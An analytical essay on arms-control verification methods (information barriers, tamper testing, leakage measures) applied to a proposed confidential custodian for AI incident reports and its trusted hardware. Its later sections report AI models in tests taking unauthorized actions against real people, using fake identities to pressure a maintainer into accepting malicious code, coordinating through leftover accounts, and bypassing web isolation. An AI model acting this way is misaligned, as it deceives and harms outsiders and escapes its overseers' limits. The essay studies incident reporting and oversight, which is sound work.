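Only 15 of the 500 parts handle raw detector signals from outside the permitted window, so an examiner looking for a leak on the circuit board can concentrate on a small area. But those signals pass through the detector and its cable before they reach the board, and a recorder hidden in either could capture everything the gate later blocks.

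Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron source. They also have not worked out how the parties would ensure that nobody had tampered with the parts during manufacture or shipping. They do not propose a certification protocol, which would have to set how many parts to destroy and how often to repeat the checks. They have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with a hoax item of a different shape.

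The analog barrier would also be less flexible, because looking for another isotope requires physical changes, whereas the parties can reprogram a digital barrier. Measuring more time windows takes longer or requires more circuits, which adds parts to check.

Methods that compare two items directly can also work without computers. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau 2025) describes laboratory tests of one such method, CONFIDANTE, and of a gamma-ray version of it. The comparison only checks whether a count stays within set limits, so a single counter could replace the digital recording equipment and computers.

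In August 2025 the team took both instruments to the Pantex weapons plant and measured two assemblies that resembled nuclear explosives but had no high explosives or electrical components. The team demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. The assemblies were much more realistic than the metal cubes and plates used in most earlier experiments, but the team was working within its own country's weapons complex and did not have to persuade a rival to accept the equipment.

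### Replaying a secret test

Vavrek and colleagues propose a test for changes made while the host has the inspector's machine. It adapts fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to find faults. The inspector first measures a radioactive source many times, using a secret sequence of randomly chosen settings, and records the results. The host then receives the machine for certification, and the parties use it in an inspection. When the machine comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences in the results.

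To allow for random error, the researchers compare each pair of spectra using a reduced chi-square statistic, much as TRIS compares an item with its template. A result well above 1 suggests tampering.

They tried this on a sodium iodide detector similar to the one in TRIS, using a caesium source and sequences of 100 measurements. They first altered the software so that it changed the data only at certain times of day. Because the random settings included the computer's clock, the test triggered the hidden code in about a third of the runs. With the alarm level at 2, the test flagged 38 of the 100 runs and raised no false alarms on the untampered machine.

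Another alteration depended on the number of gamma rays the machine had counted. The random settings changed that number, and 70 of the 100 runs raised an alarm. This time the researchers had to set the alarm level at 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted more between sequences. Even at that level, the first run on the untampered machine raised a false alarm.

The test's main advantage is that it checks the detector, electronics, software and settings together. The inspector also does not need to know where the tampering is, as long as the random settings activate it.

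A rare trigger could easily escape detection. If it responds to one in 10,000 of the settings the inspector might choose, a sequence of 100 runs would miss it 99 per cent of the time. The inspector would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of activating it at least once. At 30 seconds each, these would take more than ten days, and the original sequence would have taken just as long.

Runs with caesium would never activate a trigger that responded only to weapons plutonium or uranium. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the inspector may need standard sources of these materials, which are harder to use. Temperature is another problem. The researchers ran each pair of sequences in the same laboratory within a few hours, but an inspector might have to compare results recorded in different countries, several weeks apart. Equipment to stabilise the detector would help, but it would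 also give the host more places to tamper.

Replay testing is least suited to information barriers, where it is most needed. Vavrek and colleagues doubt its usefulness there because a barrier typically reduces the measurement to between one and six bits and has few settings to vary. If tampering changed the spectrum slightly but all the lights stayed green, the inspector would see no difference. An open mode that shows unclassified spectra would help, but hidden code might stay inactive in that mode.

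The host would also have to return a machine that had measured a warhead. The inspector could avoid this by running the test after certification but before the measurement, if the treaty allowed it. The test would then reveal many changes the host had made by that point, but none it made afterwards.

### What each method gives up, and which ones combine

| Method | Main fear it reduces | What the parties give up | Evidence so far |
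|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among copies | A recorder or switch in an individual machine | Most of the copies | A calculation that assumes examiners find all tampering |
| Host hardware with inspector firmware | A recorder in the hardware or a switch in the software | Control of the whole machine by either party | A design concept |
| Old processor | A hidden function in the original chip | Speed and computing power | 300 measurements of two arrangements of weak sources |
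| No digital parts | Hidden software or logic | Easy reprogramming and analysis of the full spectrum | Two forms of uranium distinguished by six standard deviations |
| Replay testing | A switch added while the host has the machine | Time, and possibly the host's control of a used machine | Two kinds of tampering detected in a laboratory |

Random selection works particularly well with analog electronics because it depends on examiners being able to find tampering, and they are much more likely to find it among 500 visible parts than among millions of microscopic ones. The parties could also jointly X-ray the two remaining machines, without giving either side private access. If the X-ray missed a recorder one time in ten, the 1 in 5 chance that a single doctored copy survives would fall to 1 in 50. This again assumes that the parties check the detector and cables as carefully as the circuit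 board.

An old processor could similarly make it safer to divide the hardware and firmware between the parties. The host would supply a board built around a well-documented chip, and the inspector would supply a program of a few thousand bytes. Both would have less to examine than with an FPGA. They would still have to confirm that the processor was genuine, and it might be too slow for the detailed calculations that some attribute systems need.

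Vavrek and colleagues suggest running different test sequences on several copies of the equipment at once. Ten machines could complete the 30,000 runs in about a day. This would work well against a switch present in every copy, but less well if the host had altered only one, because that machine would run only a tenth of the tests.

These combinations can greatly reduce the number of places to hide a recorder or a switch. Someone still has to guard the chosen machine between its last check and the measurement, because a host with access to it could replace a resistor as well as a microchip. The inspector also has to check the room, because a hidden radioactive source could mislead an analog detector as easily as a digital one.

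## How much does a pass or fail answer give away?

Random selection, old chips and analog circuits help stop secrets from leaking by routes other than the display, but the inspector also learns something from the display itself. In *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System*, Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson (2001) looked for ways a host's secrets might leak, including through hidden transmitters, the switch between open and secure modes, and calibration, when the machine writes to memory while taking data. But they assumed that the machine's outputs were unclassified. That assumption is reasonable for one answer to a well-chosen question, but less so as answers accumulate.

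Agreeing on what to test may reveal information before the machine measures anything. Vavrek and colleagues point out that attributes have to describe real warheads, so the attributes themselves may be sensitive. A host that agrees to a test for more than two kilograms of plutonium has already told the inspector roughly what to expect.

### Counting what the inspector learns

An answer carries information to the extent that it changes what the inspector believes. Let p(x) be the probability that the inspector gives to a possible value x of the secret beforehand, and p(x|y) the probability after seeing the answer y. The information gain, in bits, is:

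gain = Σ p(x|y) × log₂[p(x|y) ÷ p(x)]

The sum covers every possible value. If all the values in a range are equally likely and the answer rules some out, the gain is the number of times the range has halved.

Suppose the inspector thinks a core's plutonium mass is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight kilograms, and the machine makes no errors. If the minimum mass for a pass is four kilograms, a pass halves the range and gives the inspector one bit of information. If the minimum is seven, the same green light leaves an eighth of the range and gives three bits. An inspector who already knew that the mass was between seven and eight kilograms would learn nothing from either pass.

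An inspector can therefore learn more than one bit from a display with two possible answers when the answer is a surprise. Surprises should be rare, so the inspector's expected gain is at most one bit. With the limit at seven kilograms, it is about 0.54 bits. But that figure depends on the inspector's own expectations, which may be wrong.

### Ten questions or a hundred repeats

If the inspector could choose a new limit for each test, ten answers would be enough to find the mass almost exactly. The inspector would start at four kilograms, move to two or six depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would narrow the range from eight kilograms to about eight grams, though measurement errors would stop a real search sooner.

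No host would knowingly allow this, but several agreements with different limits could have a similar effect. Anderson and colleagues report that the Trilateral Initiative defined its minimum mass separately for each facility. If a type of component passed at facilities with minimums of two and three kilograms, and the host never sent it to one with a minimum of four, the inspector could guess that its mass was between three and four kilograms.

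A fixed limit prevents the search, but repeated tests still reveal how often an item passes. Because measurements have random error, that rate depends on how close the item's true value is to the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, a pass rate of 69 per cent means the true value is half a standard error on the passing side. In the earlier example of an isotope ratio, with a limit of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.01, the inspector could work out that the true ratio was about 0.095.

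A hundred tests would give the pass rate to within about five percentage points, and the ratio to within about 0.0013. An inspector who saw all 100 readings and averaged them would get the ratio to within 0.001, which is only slightly better. A barrier therefore gives the host very little protection against unlimited repeat tests when the ratio is close to the limit.

Distance from the limit gives much more protection. An item with a ratio of 0.06 would almost certainly pass all 100 tests, and the inspector could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the ratio was below about 0.08. These calculations assume that the errors are independent and that the inspector knows their size. A constant error, such as one caused by the container, would not average out over repeated tests.

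Hosts therefore have a reason to prefer limits far from the real values, but Göttsche and Kirchner want them as close as possible to give inspectors more confidence.

Limiting repeat tests on each warhead is also not enough, because warheads of one type are nearly alike. Testing 100 of them once each could reveal almost as much about the design as testing one 100 times.

Recent simulations of a related method show how much repeated measurements can reveal together. In one of the MIT schemes that use a masking foil, a single detector records how much radiation gets through the object, so each measurement produces one number instead of an image. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) simulated 1,030 such measurements of three objects, with one per cent random error. They reconstructed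 a solid ball and the layers of objects with two and three shells from these numbers.

The task was easier than a real one because the objects were symmetrical, the researchers knew where the centres were, and they left out the masking foil. Each measurement also gave a number, which can carry much more information than a pass or a fail. Fichtlscherer and colleagues say that a very small set of measurements could not reveal the geometry, so the scheme's secrecy depends partly on how many measurements the host allows.

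Warhead measurements are slow, which somewhat limits how often they can be repeated. At an hour each, as in the American demonstration of 2000, 100 measurements would take more than four days. A machine custodian could answer 100 questions about stored records in seconds, so its users would have to agree on how many questions to allow.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure that a host could apply to any verification method. It counts how much closer a measurement brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. They assume that the host knows how its warheads really vary, that both sides fully understand the measurement, and that the inspector updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The average learning then has two parts:

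learning = natural learning + corrective learning

Natural learning is the mutual information between the secret and the results, which measures how closely the results follow real differences between warheads. The host can calculate it without knowing the inspector's beliefs. Corrective learning measures how far the results differ from what the inspector expected, so the host has to guess it.

Macdonald and Kemp call natural learning a useful lower bound on the total, which they note has no general upper bound. But the lower bound can be zero when every warhead of a type shares the same secret value. Suppose they all contain 7.5 kilograms of plutonium, a pass requires at least seven, and the inspector expects one chance in eight of a pass. The inspector then learns three bits from the first pass, all of them corrective, and the host could not have foreseen this from its own calculation.

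The test of this measure used 10,000 simulated warheads, each with one secret number, and let an inspector take up to 100 measurements of each warhead. The measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's estimate. The correlation was 0.45 for the fall in Shannon entropy, the usual way to count how much uncertainty a measurement removes.

The difference between the two measures matters most when an inspector becomes sure of something false. In a second simulation, they added a secret random amount to the results, and the inspector settled on values that were wrong by 9.5 on average, when the true values averaged about 40. This registered as learning under entropy, but their measure fell in almost every case. An inspector also tends to learn less from later measurements than from earlier ones, though the total learned can keep growing.

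These simulations compared two ways of scoring leakage. They did not score actual verification protocols, so they cannot settle whether a conventional barrier leaks more than a masking foil or a preloaded detector.

A group at Sandia tried to avoid guessing what the inspector believes. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, also use mutual information, but they calculate it for every possible set of starting beliefs and take the highest result:

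worst-case leakage = maximum of I(secret; answer)

In their worked example, a genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. A detector counts gamma rays in one energy range, and a light shows "valid" if the count is close enough to the count expected from a genuine item. With a fairly wide range of acceptable counts, the light leaked nearly 0.8 of the one bit needed to identify the second isotope.

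The light can leak this much because the inspector may already have narrowed down the possibilities. Suppose the inspector thinks the container holds either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium. A "valid" light then shows both that the item is genuine and which isotope it contains.

Reinhardt and colleagues found much less leakage when they accepted only counts within one standard deviation of the expected value. However, with a range that narrow, roughly a third or more of genuine items would fail because of random error alone. A second design, with a separate range for each kind of genuine item, leaked a large amount of information at every setting.

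Macdonald and Kemp acknowledge that the host cannot know the inspector's beliefs exactly, so they use the worst case. This is sensible for a host, but it may rule out a useful test because of beliefs that no real inspector holds. The two sides must also agree on what the secret is before they can calculate anything. Macdonald and Kemp suggest a standard list of protected properties. That seems workable if each host keeps its ranking of them private, since they expect the ranking to be sensitive too.

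The Sandia example used simulated laboratory sources. Its firmest conclusion is a logical one, that an answer reveals nothing about a secret only if the two are statistically independent. Zero-knowledge proofs set the same condition for an honest host. This condition is hard to meet in an attribute test because the properties that identify a warhead are often the ones the host wants to hide.

### What a red light means

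A fail usually changes the inspector's beliefs more than a pass, because an honest host presents only items that it expects to pass. In the invented figures used earlier for the British-Norwegian barrier, one item in ten is a hoax, and the machine wrongly fails five per cent of genuine items and wrongly passes one per cent of hoaxes. A pass lowers the chance of a hoax from ten per cent to about 0.1 per cent, a gain of 0.14 bits. A fail raises it to more than two in three, a gain of 1.4 bits.

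The inspection is supposed to reveal whether the host is honest. But nearly a third of the fails in this example come from genuine items, and the light does not show why an item failed. The host may know the reason but be unable to give it without describing the warhead.

Göttsche and Kirchner expect the host to deal with an inconclusive result. They think it would be in the host's interest to offer another method or declare the shielding around the item. This is fair in that only the host knows what is in the container, but a false failure then puts pressure on an honest host to reveal more. That pressure gives an inspector who wants design information a reason to prefer a strict limit.

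The parties may not even agree on who must explain their decisions to whom. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in which the inspectors did not expect to justify their equipment checks or their advice on whether to use the equipment. The hosts expected an equal part in those checks, partly because mistakes could lead to "wrongful non-verification of the treaty". A red light would raise the same problem as this equipment dispute, since someone else's error can deny an honest host credit for disarming.

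### Rules that limit the leak

The parties can prevent inspectors from finding a secret value by repeatedly halving its possible range if they fix the limits in advance. For their analog system, Kowitt and colleagues would have treaty negotiators set the measurement windows, the measuring time, the statistical test and its threshold. The host should also compare the limits across all its agreements, because inspectors can combine the answers they get under each one.

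The parties can limit what repeated tests reveal by capping the number of tests and having the machine combine several readings behind the barrier into a single pass or fail light. The cap also has to cover all warheads of one type together, unless the pass threshold is far enough from their true value that hardly any of them fail.

A treaty could still allow one retest after a fail. If errors are independent, then with the figures above a retest would cut false failures from five per cent to 0.25 per cent and raise the chance of passing a hoax from one per cent to about two. It would not help an honest host whose item failed because of heavy shielding, since the second test would probably fail for the same reason. For such cases the parties could agree beforehand on a second method and on which facts about the container the host would then declare.

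A breakdown needs different treatment from a fail result. Hirsch and colleagues want the machine to shut down immediately after an error or interruption, keeping its calibration if possible but no measurement data.

### Hiding a fact or declassifying it

The British laboratory considers any useful part of a spectrum too sensitive to share. This view resembles the Sandia condition, since a measurement that helps identify a warhead probably depends on the warhead's design. But the Sandia measure also allows for leaks of different sizes, and a government could decide that a small leak is worth accepting.

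According to Anderson and colleagues, the British programme started from the position that no classified information would be released, partly to discover where the sensitive points lay. If adequate verification proved impossible on those terms, officials could in principle recommend that the government release some, but they would have to justify it.

Anderson and colleagues want the United Kingdom to go further, and they propose a minimum set of relaxations to its secrecy rules. They also suggest asking the five recognized nuclear-weapon states which information would actually help someone build a bomb. They report that, according to an American government study of 1996–97, reasonable confidence would probably require an agreement to exchange classified data. In the Federation of American Scientists' account of that study, information no more sensitive than "Confidential" was expected to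 give at most moderate confidence.

The laboratory's staff had better evidence about what a spectrum reveals than Anderson and colleagues, who lacked the clearance to examine the experimental reports. British researchers had measured Polaris and Trident warheads and confirmed that a detailed gamma spectrum reveals classified information. But those measurements do not show how much harm disclosing each fact would do, which is the question Anderson and colleagues want governments to ask.

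The leakage calculations also show an advantage of declassification. If a host declared that its plutonium had an isotope ratio of 0.06, the machine could test for a value close to 0.06 instead of anything below 0.1. The test would be stricter, and repeated answers would reveal little beyond what the host had already published. The host could never make the ratio secret again, but it would know what it had revealed, which is harder to judge when an inspector accumulates passes and fails over time.

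Anderson and colleagues also raise the possibility of destroying some of the secrets before measuring. If the host shredded the plutonium core inside the sealed dismantling area, its shape would no longer need protection, and inspectors could examine the material more closely as it came out. They would still need other evidence that the material had come from a warhead.

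## Which facts about an AI incident could be reduced to a yes or no?

American engineers could reduce the inspection of a plutonium core to six pass-or-fail tests because they knew beforehand which measurable properties mattered. The designers of a machine custodian for AI incidents would need their own list of yes-or-no questions. They could start with what AI companies already have to report.

### What companies have to report

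In California, a law known as SB 53 covers developers of very large general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists what goes into an incident report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- the date
- the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident"
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
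- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Four kinds of event qualify, and three of them require actual harm. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death or injury. The second is a developer's loss of control of a model, with the same result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over a billion dollars' worth of property. The fourth is a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic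 risk.

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on incident reporting. The European and Californian reporting systems have already produced different outcomes for one event. In the summer of 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the European authorities, while Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

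The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 seems to add no duty to report incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) both describe four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Neither mentions reporting incidents to the government or to other companies.

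In October a federal task force demanded immediate disclosure. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force then assigned an official to design the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), so its demand came before there was a procedure for meeting it.

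Companies and the government also share some security information. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information about software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. Such vulnerabilities are easier to share than an account of how a company's own model misbehaved.

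### Attributes, comparisons and narrative

SB 53 does not provide for a machine custodian, so the following sorting is an inference from its wording.

| What California requires | What a machine could release | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Whether the incident happened in the past 30 days | The exact date |
| Reasons it qualifies | Which of the four legal categories applies | The evidence and reasoning |
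| Short description | Whether a rival's record has the same agreed features | Anything nobody had listed as a feature |
| Internal use | Yes or no | What the developer was using the model for |

The date, the legal category and internal use could each be reduced to yes-or-no attributes. These are easy to release but don't tell rivals much about what to fix. They may also identify the company more easily than they appear to. If six companies share a custodian and one learns that another member has had an incident, it has only five candidates.

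Rivals would probably learn more by asking whether another company has seen the same failure. The companies would first have to describe their incidents using a common list of features, such as whether a model contacted people outside a test. The machine could then report a match without showing either record.

The features have to be fairly specific. Suppose an incident has three listed features, each of which occurs independently in one incident in ten. One unrelated record in 1,000 would share all three, so a search of 100 unrelated records would produce a false match about ten per cent of the time. With only one such feature, a false match would be almost certain. Requiring more features, however, would make the machine miss failures that had the same cause but differed in detail.

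The short description is a narrative. A machine could extract features from it, but a pass-or-fail light cannot show how one event led to another or why the developer's precautions failed.

### One incident, three kinds of answer

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their developers' filters against cyber misuse.

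In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The table gives some questions that a custodian might have had on its list. The answers are inferences from AISI's account.

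| Question | Answer | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a critical safety incident under Californian law? | Apparently no | No warning |
| Did a model act against outside people or systems without permission? | Yes | They check their own tests that allow internet access |
| Did a model try to deceive people outside the test? | Yes | They look for messages and accounts their models created |
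| Did models from more than one developer take unauthorized actions? | Yes | They don't dismiss it as one company's problem |
| Did a model break out of its test environment? | No | Some may be wrongly reassured |

The first answer is no because nobody was hurt and the model deceived outsiders, while California's definition covers deception of the developer. A custodian that used only the legal categories would have given no warning.

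The last question is a natural one after the Hugging Face breach, in which, as Deutscher reports, OpenAI's model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. AISI's models already had internet access, so they didn't need to break out. A "no" might therefore have reassured the companies that most needed to check, because they also allowed internet access by design.

Answers to the right yes-or-no questions could have alerted other developers to one incident up to a week before it became public. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the test within an hour. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

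A comparison would have been harder, because a company can only match incidents it has noticed. To find incidents it had missed, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts containing nearly four million messages, as iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If an automatic search of that many transcripts wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce about 40 false flags. A machine that answered "yes" whenever it found a flag would answer "yes" to nearly everyone. To keep the chance of any false flag below five per cent, the search could wrongly flag no more than about one transcript in 780,000.

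The alternative is for people to read the flagged transcripts. A company's own staff could do this without showing rivals anything, but the rivals would then have to trust the staff's answer.

Most of what AISI learned was narrative. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. If a custodian had answered "yes" when asked whether the instructions were faulty, rivals might reasonably have concluded that the fault explained the behaviour. AISI rejects that as a full explanation because in other runs a model behaved this way even with correct instructions.

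AISI found other causes too. Nobody had told the models not to deceive people or misuse their internet access, and no system was monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI now plans to make staff justify internet access for each test, to monitor tests in real time and to check that models can solve each task in the intended way. Other developers can copy these measures because AISI published its reasons for them.

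Some important questions had no yes or no answer at the time. In August, AISI could not tell when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. A custodian would need a third answer, "not known", and a way to update it. Rivals also could not have learned from the answers in the table why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines that question and draws broader lessons. It was published in October, almost three months after the incident.

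### Whether the record is true

Plutonium emits neutrons whatever the host says about it, but an incident record has no such physical signature. It consists of what people wrote and computers logged, and the company it could embarrass usually controls it. A custodian could therefore process the record perfectly and still give a false answer because the record was wrong or incomplete.

The likely form of cheating is different too. A state gets credit for dismantling a warhead only if it presents one, so a dishonest state has to make a hoax item. An AI company that wants to hide an incident can leave it out of the records it submits. The custodian would then correctly report that it held no matching incident, and rivals would wrongly conclude that none had occurred.

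The AISI case was unusually favourable in this respect because a government tester held the logs and the misbehaving models belonged to other organisations. AISI had its own mistakes to admit, but little reason to protect the models' reputations.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It does much less to prevent silence about smaller incidents, which developers don't have to report.

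When a model acts on someone else's system, the system's owner may have an independent record, which is the nearest equivalent to a physical signature. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. Hoefer reports that in another case an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US government website, where the State Department could check for them. An incident that stays inside a company may leave no such record.

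No reference item exists for incidents either, because no genuine incident could serve as the standard for all later ones. A company's logs could partly take its place if the company sent the custodian a hash of them each hour, much as in the punched-card scheme for templates. After an incident, the company would submit the logs themselves, and the custodian would check that they produced the same hash. If each hash also covered the previous one, nobody could remove an hour of logs without the custodian noticing.

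This would prevent a company from rewriting its records after it realised they were damaging. But matching codes would not show that the original logs were complete or accurate, or that the computer running the model was keeping logs at all.

An investigator with broad access can look for what a company left out. After several incidents in its own testing, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters. The six companies in the White House accord also plan to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They could check a sample of the logs against what a company told the custodian.

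Judging by AISI's figures, random sampling would be much better at revealing a pattern than at finding a single serious event. Ten of the 122 runs had unauthorized actions. An auditor who read 20 runs at random would have had an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of those ten, but only a 16 per cent chance of including any particular run, such as the worst one.

### Failures that nobody has defined

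Weapons plutonium has the same isotopes from one decade to the next, so negotiators can spend years choosing a test for it. AI models and their failures change every few months. For the first time, AISI saw a model direct social engineering (manipulating people to get around security) at real people. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A list of questions written in June would probably not have covered these behaviors.

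Even familiar events are hard to classify. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which records the discussions at an international meeting, calls definitions of AI incidents "inconsistent and unclear". Two companies could honestly give different answers about the same behaviour.

A custodian could add an open question, such as whether anything had happened that other developers should urgently check for. Companies would interpret the question differently, which makes it a poor attribute, but it would let them warn of something new. The custodian's members could then agree on a more precise question.

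### An early alert or a full explanation

Inspectors can usually afford to wait for a reliable result, because a warhead in a sealed container is unlikely to do anything overnight. Developers may have less time, since a rival could be running a similar model under similar conditions. It makes sense for a developer to search its logs whenever:

chance of a similar problem × loss avoided > cost of the search

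A search that costs $100,000 is worth running if it has even a two per cent chance of preventing a $10 million loss. Companies could therefore send a "yes" while still unsure and withdraw it later, much as SB 53 lets developers amend a report. The main limit is that rivals would start ignoring the alerts if too many proved false.

Recent events support the value of alerts, though they are better evidence for prompt disclosure than for a one-word answer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Knowing that such a failure had happened elsewhere seems to have been enough to make them look, but they were responding to a public account that described the failure. A bare "yes" would have given them less idea of where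 to search.

Yes-or-no answers could still improve on what rival developers receive now. California exempts AI incident reports from public records requests. State officials may share them with lawmakers and other agencies, but even then companies' trade secrets may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) explains. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymous, combined information. An incident reported in February might not appear in it until the following January. A company that refuses to give competitors its test transcripts might agree to tell them within a day that one of its models had attacked an outside system.

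GovAI argues that only thorough investigations can establish how and why AI systems misbehave, and that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone carries them out. It notes that even limited, voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons about what developers needed to change. An alert may be enough for a company to decide to turn off internet access for the weekend, but the company needs to know what went wrong to decide how to restore it safely.

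These arguments are compatible if companies send the alert first and provide the explanation later. A company might treat the alert as the end of its obligation, especially if the explanation was embarrassing. A treaty or law could prevent this by requiring the company to give a full account to a regulator or an independent investigator within a set time after each "yes". But the regulator or investigator would then have to read the confidential record, so the companies would still need someone they all trusted.

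## Would rivals trust the hardware of an AI incident custodian?

A machine custodian for incident records would probably run on trusted hardware, which cloud companies already rent out. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, controls access to it and usually encrypts what it stores there. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that this shields code and data even from the cloud provider's own operating system. With incident records, the process might go like this:

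1. The companies agree on a program, and each calculates its hash.
2. The operator loads the program into the protected area, and the chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs that hash with a key derived from a secret inside it. The chip's maker vouches for the key with a certificate.
4. Each company checks the signature and the hash, then encrypts its records so that only the program in the protected area can read them.
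5. The program compares the records and releases the agreed answer.

Engineers call the signed statement in step three an attestation. A company can check one from anywhere, whereas a warhead inspector has to travel to examine a detector. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the chip maker AMD's version, warns that an attestation proves only which code the chip loaded. The companies would still have to check that the code was correct.

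### Who has the machine in private

In a warhead inspection, the host has a secret to protect and the inspector doubts the host's claims. With incident records, every company is both the host of its own records and an inspector of everyone else's. It therefore fears that the machine contains a hidden recorder that would pass its records to rivals, or a hidden switch that would make the machine report no match when a rival has something to hide.

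MacArthur, Hauck and Thron expected reciprocity to discourage abuse in arms control. Reciprocity should help here too, because every member would have its own records in the machine. But a company that had submitted little would have less to lose from a leak.

The chip maker also has private possession of the chip before anyone else sees it, and the data-centre operator has it from installation onwards. Users of AMD's system have to trust that AMD built no backdoors into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and left no exploitable flaws in the firmware. They also have to trust the operator not to attack the chip physically. These parties may not be neutral. Google, for example, rents out such machines and also develops AI models.

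The answer to the Los Alamos team's question about who gets the equipment last is therefore the operator, who has it every day.

A trusted chip is also a sealed box with a secret key, the kind of device the same team wanted both sides to refuse. AMD's chips sign attestations with ECDSA, a relative of the ElGamal scheme in which Simmons found a way to hide messages. Sakurai notes that makers know either the signing key or the secret behind it. A dishonest maker could therefore design a chip that hid up to 384 bits in each signature for the maker to read later, enough for 19 incident records of 20 yes-or-no features each. Nothing suggests that AMD does this, but the companies could not rule it out by checking the signatures.

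### Attacks on the protected area

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can break this protection cheaply. Sakurai describes two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both use a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. The attacks exploit a shortcut in the chip's memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can learn from repetitions.

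*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the TEE.fail attack at about $1,000 and the time at about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a signing key and forged an attestation for nonsensical software, and the attestation passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An operator who did this to a custodian could show every company a forged attestation that passed verification for the agreed program while a different program copied their records.

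The problem extends to the processors that run AI models. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia, the leading maker, relies on Intel's and AMD's protected areas for its own system, and that the researchers broke Nvidia's attestation too.

The chip makers did not promise a fix. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigations, and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research. This position is reasonable for customers who trust their cloud provider and mainly fear outsiders. But it excludes attackers with physical access to the hardware, who would be among those that rivals sharing a custodian worry about most.

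Sakurai explains that a repair would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for such a change. Earlier consumer chips resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with each write to memory, but their maker has discontinued them, partly because of performance.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for that machine's particular chip, and Intel has a similar scheme. The certificate would stop an outsider from passing off a machine in a private laboratory as the custodian. It would not help if the companies suspected the organisation itself, because Sakurai's analysis excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines.

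Guarding the building is not always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys from one generation of AMD server processors.

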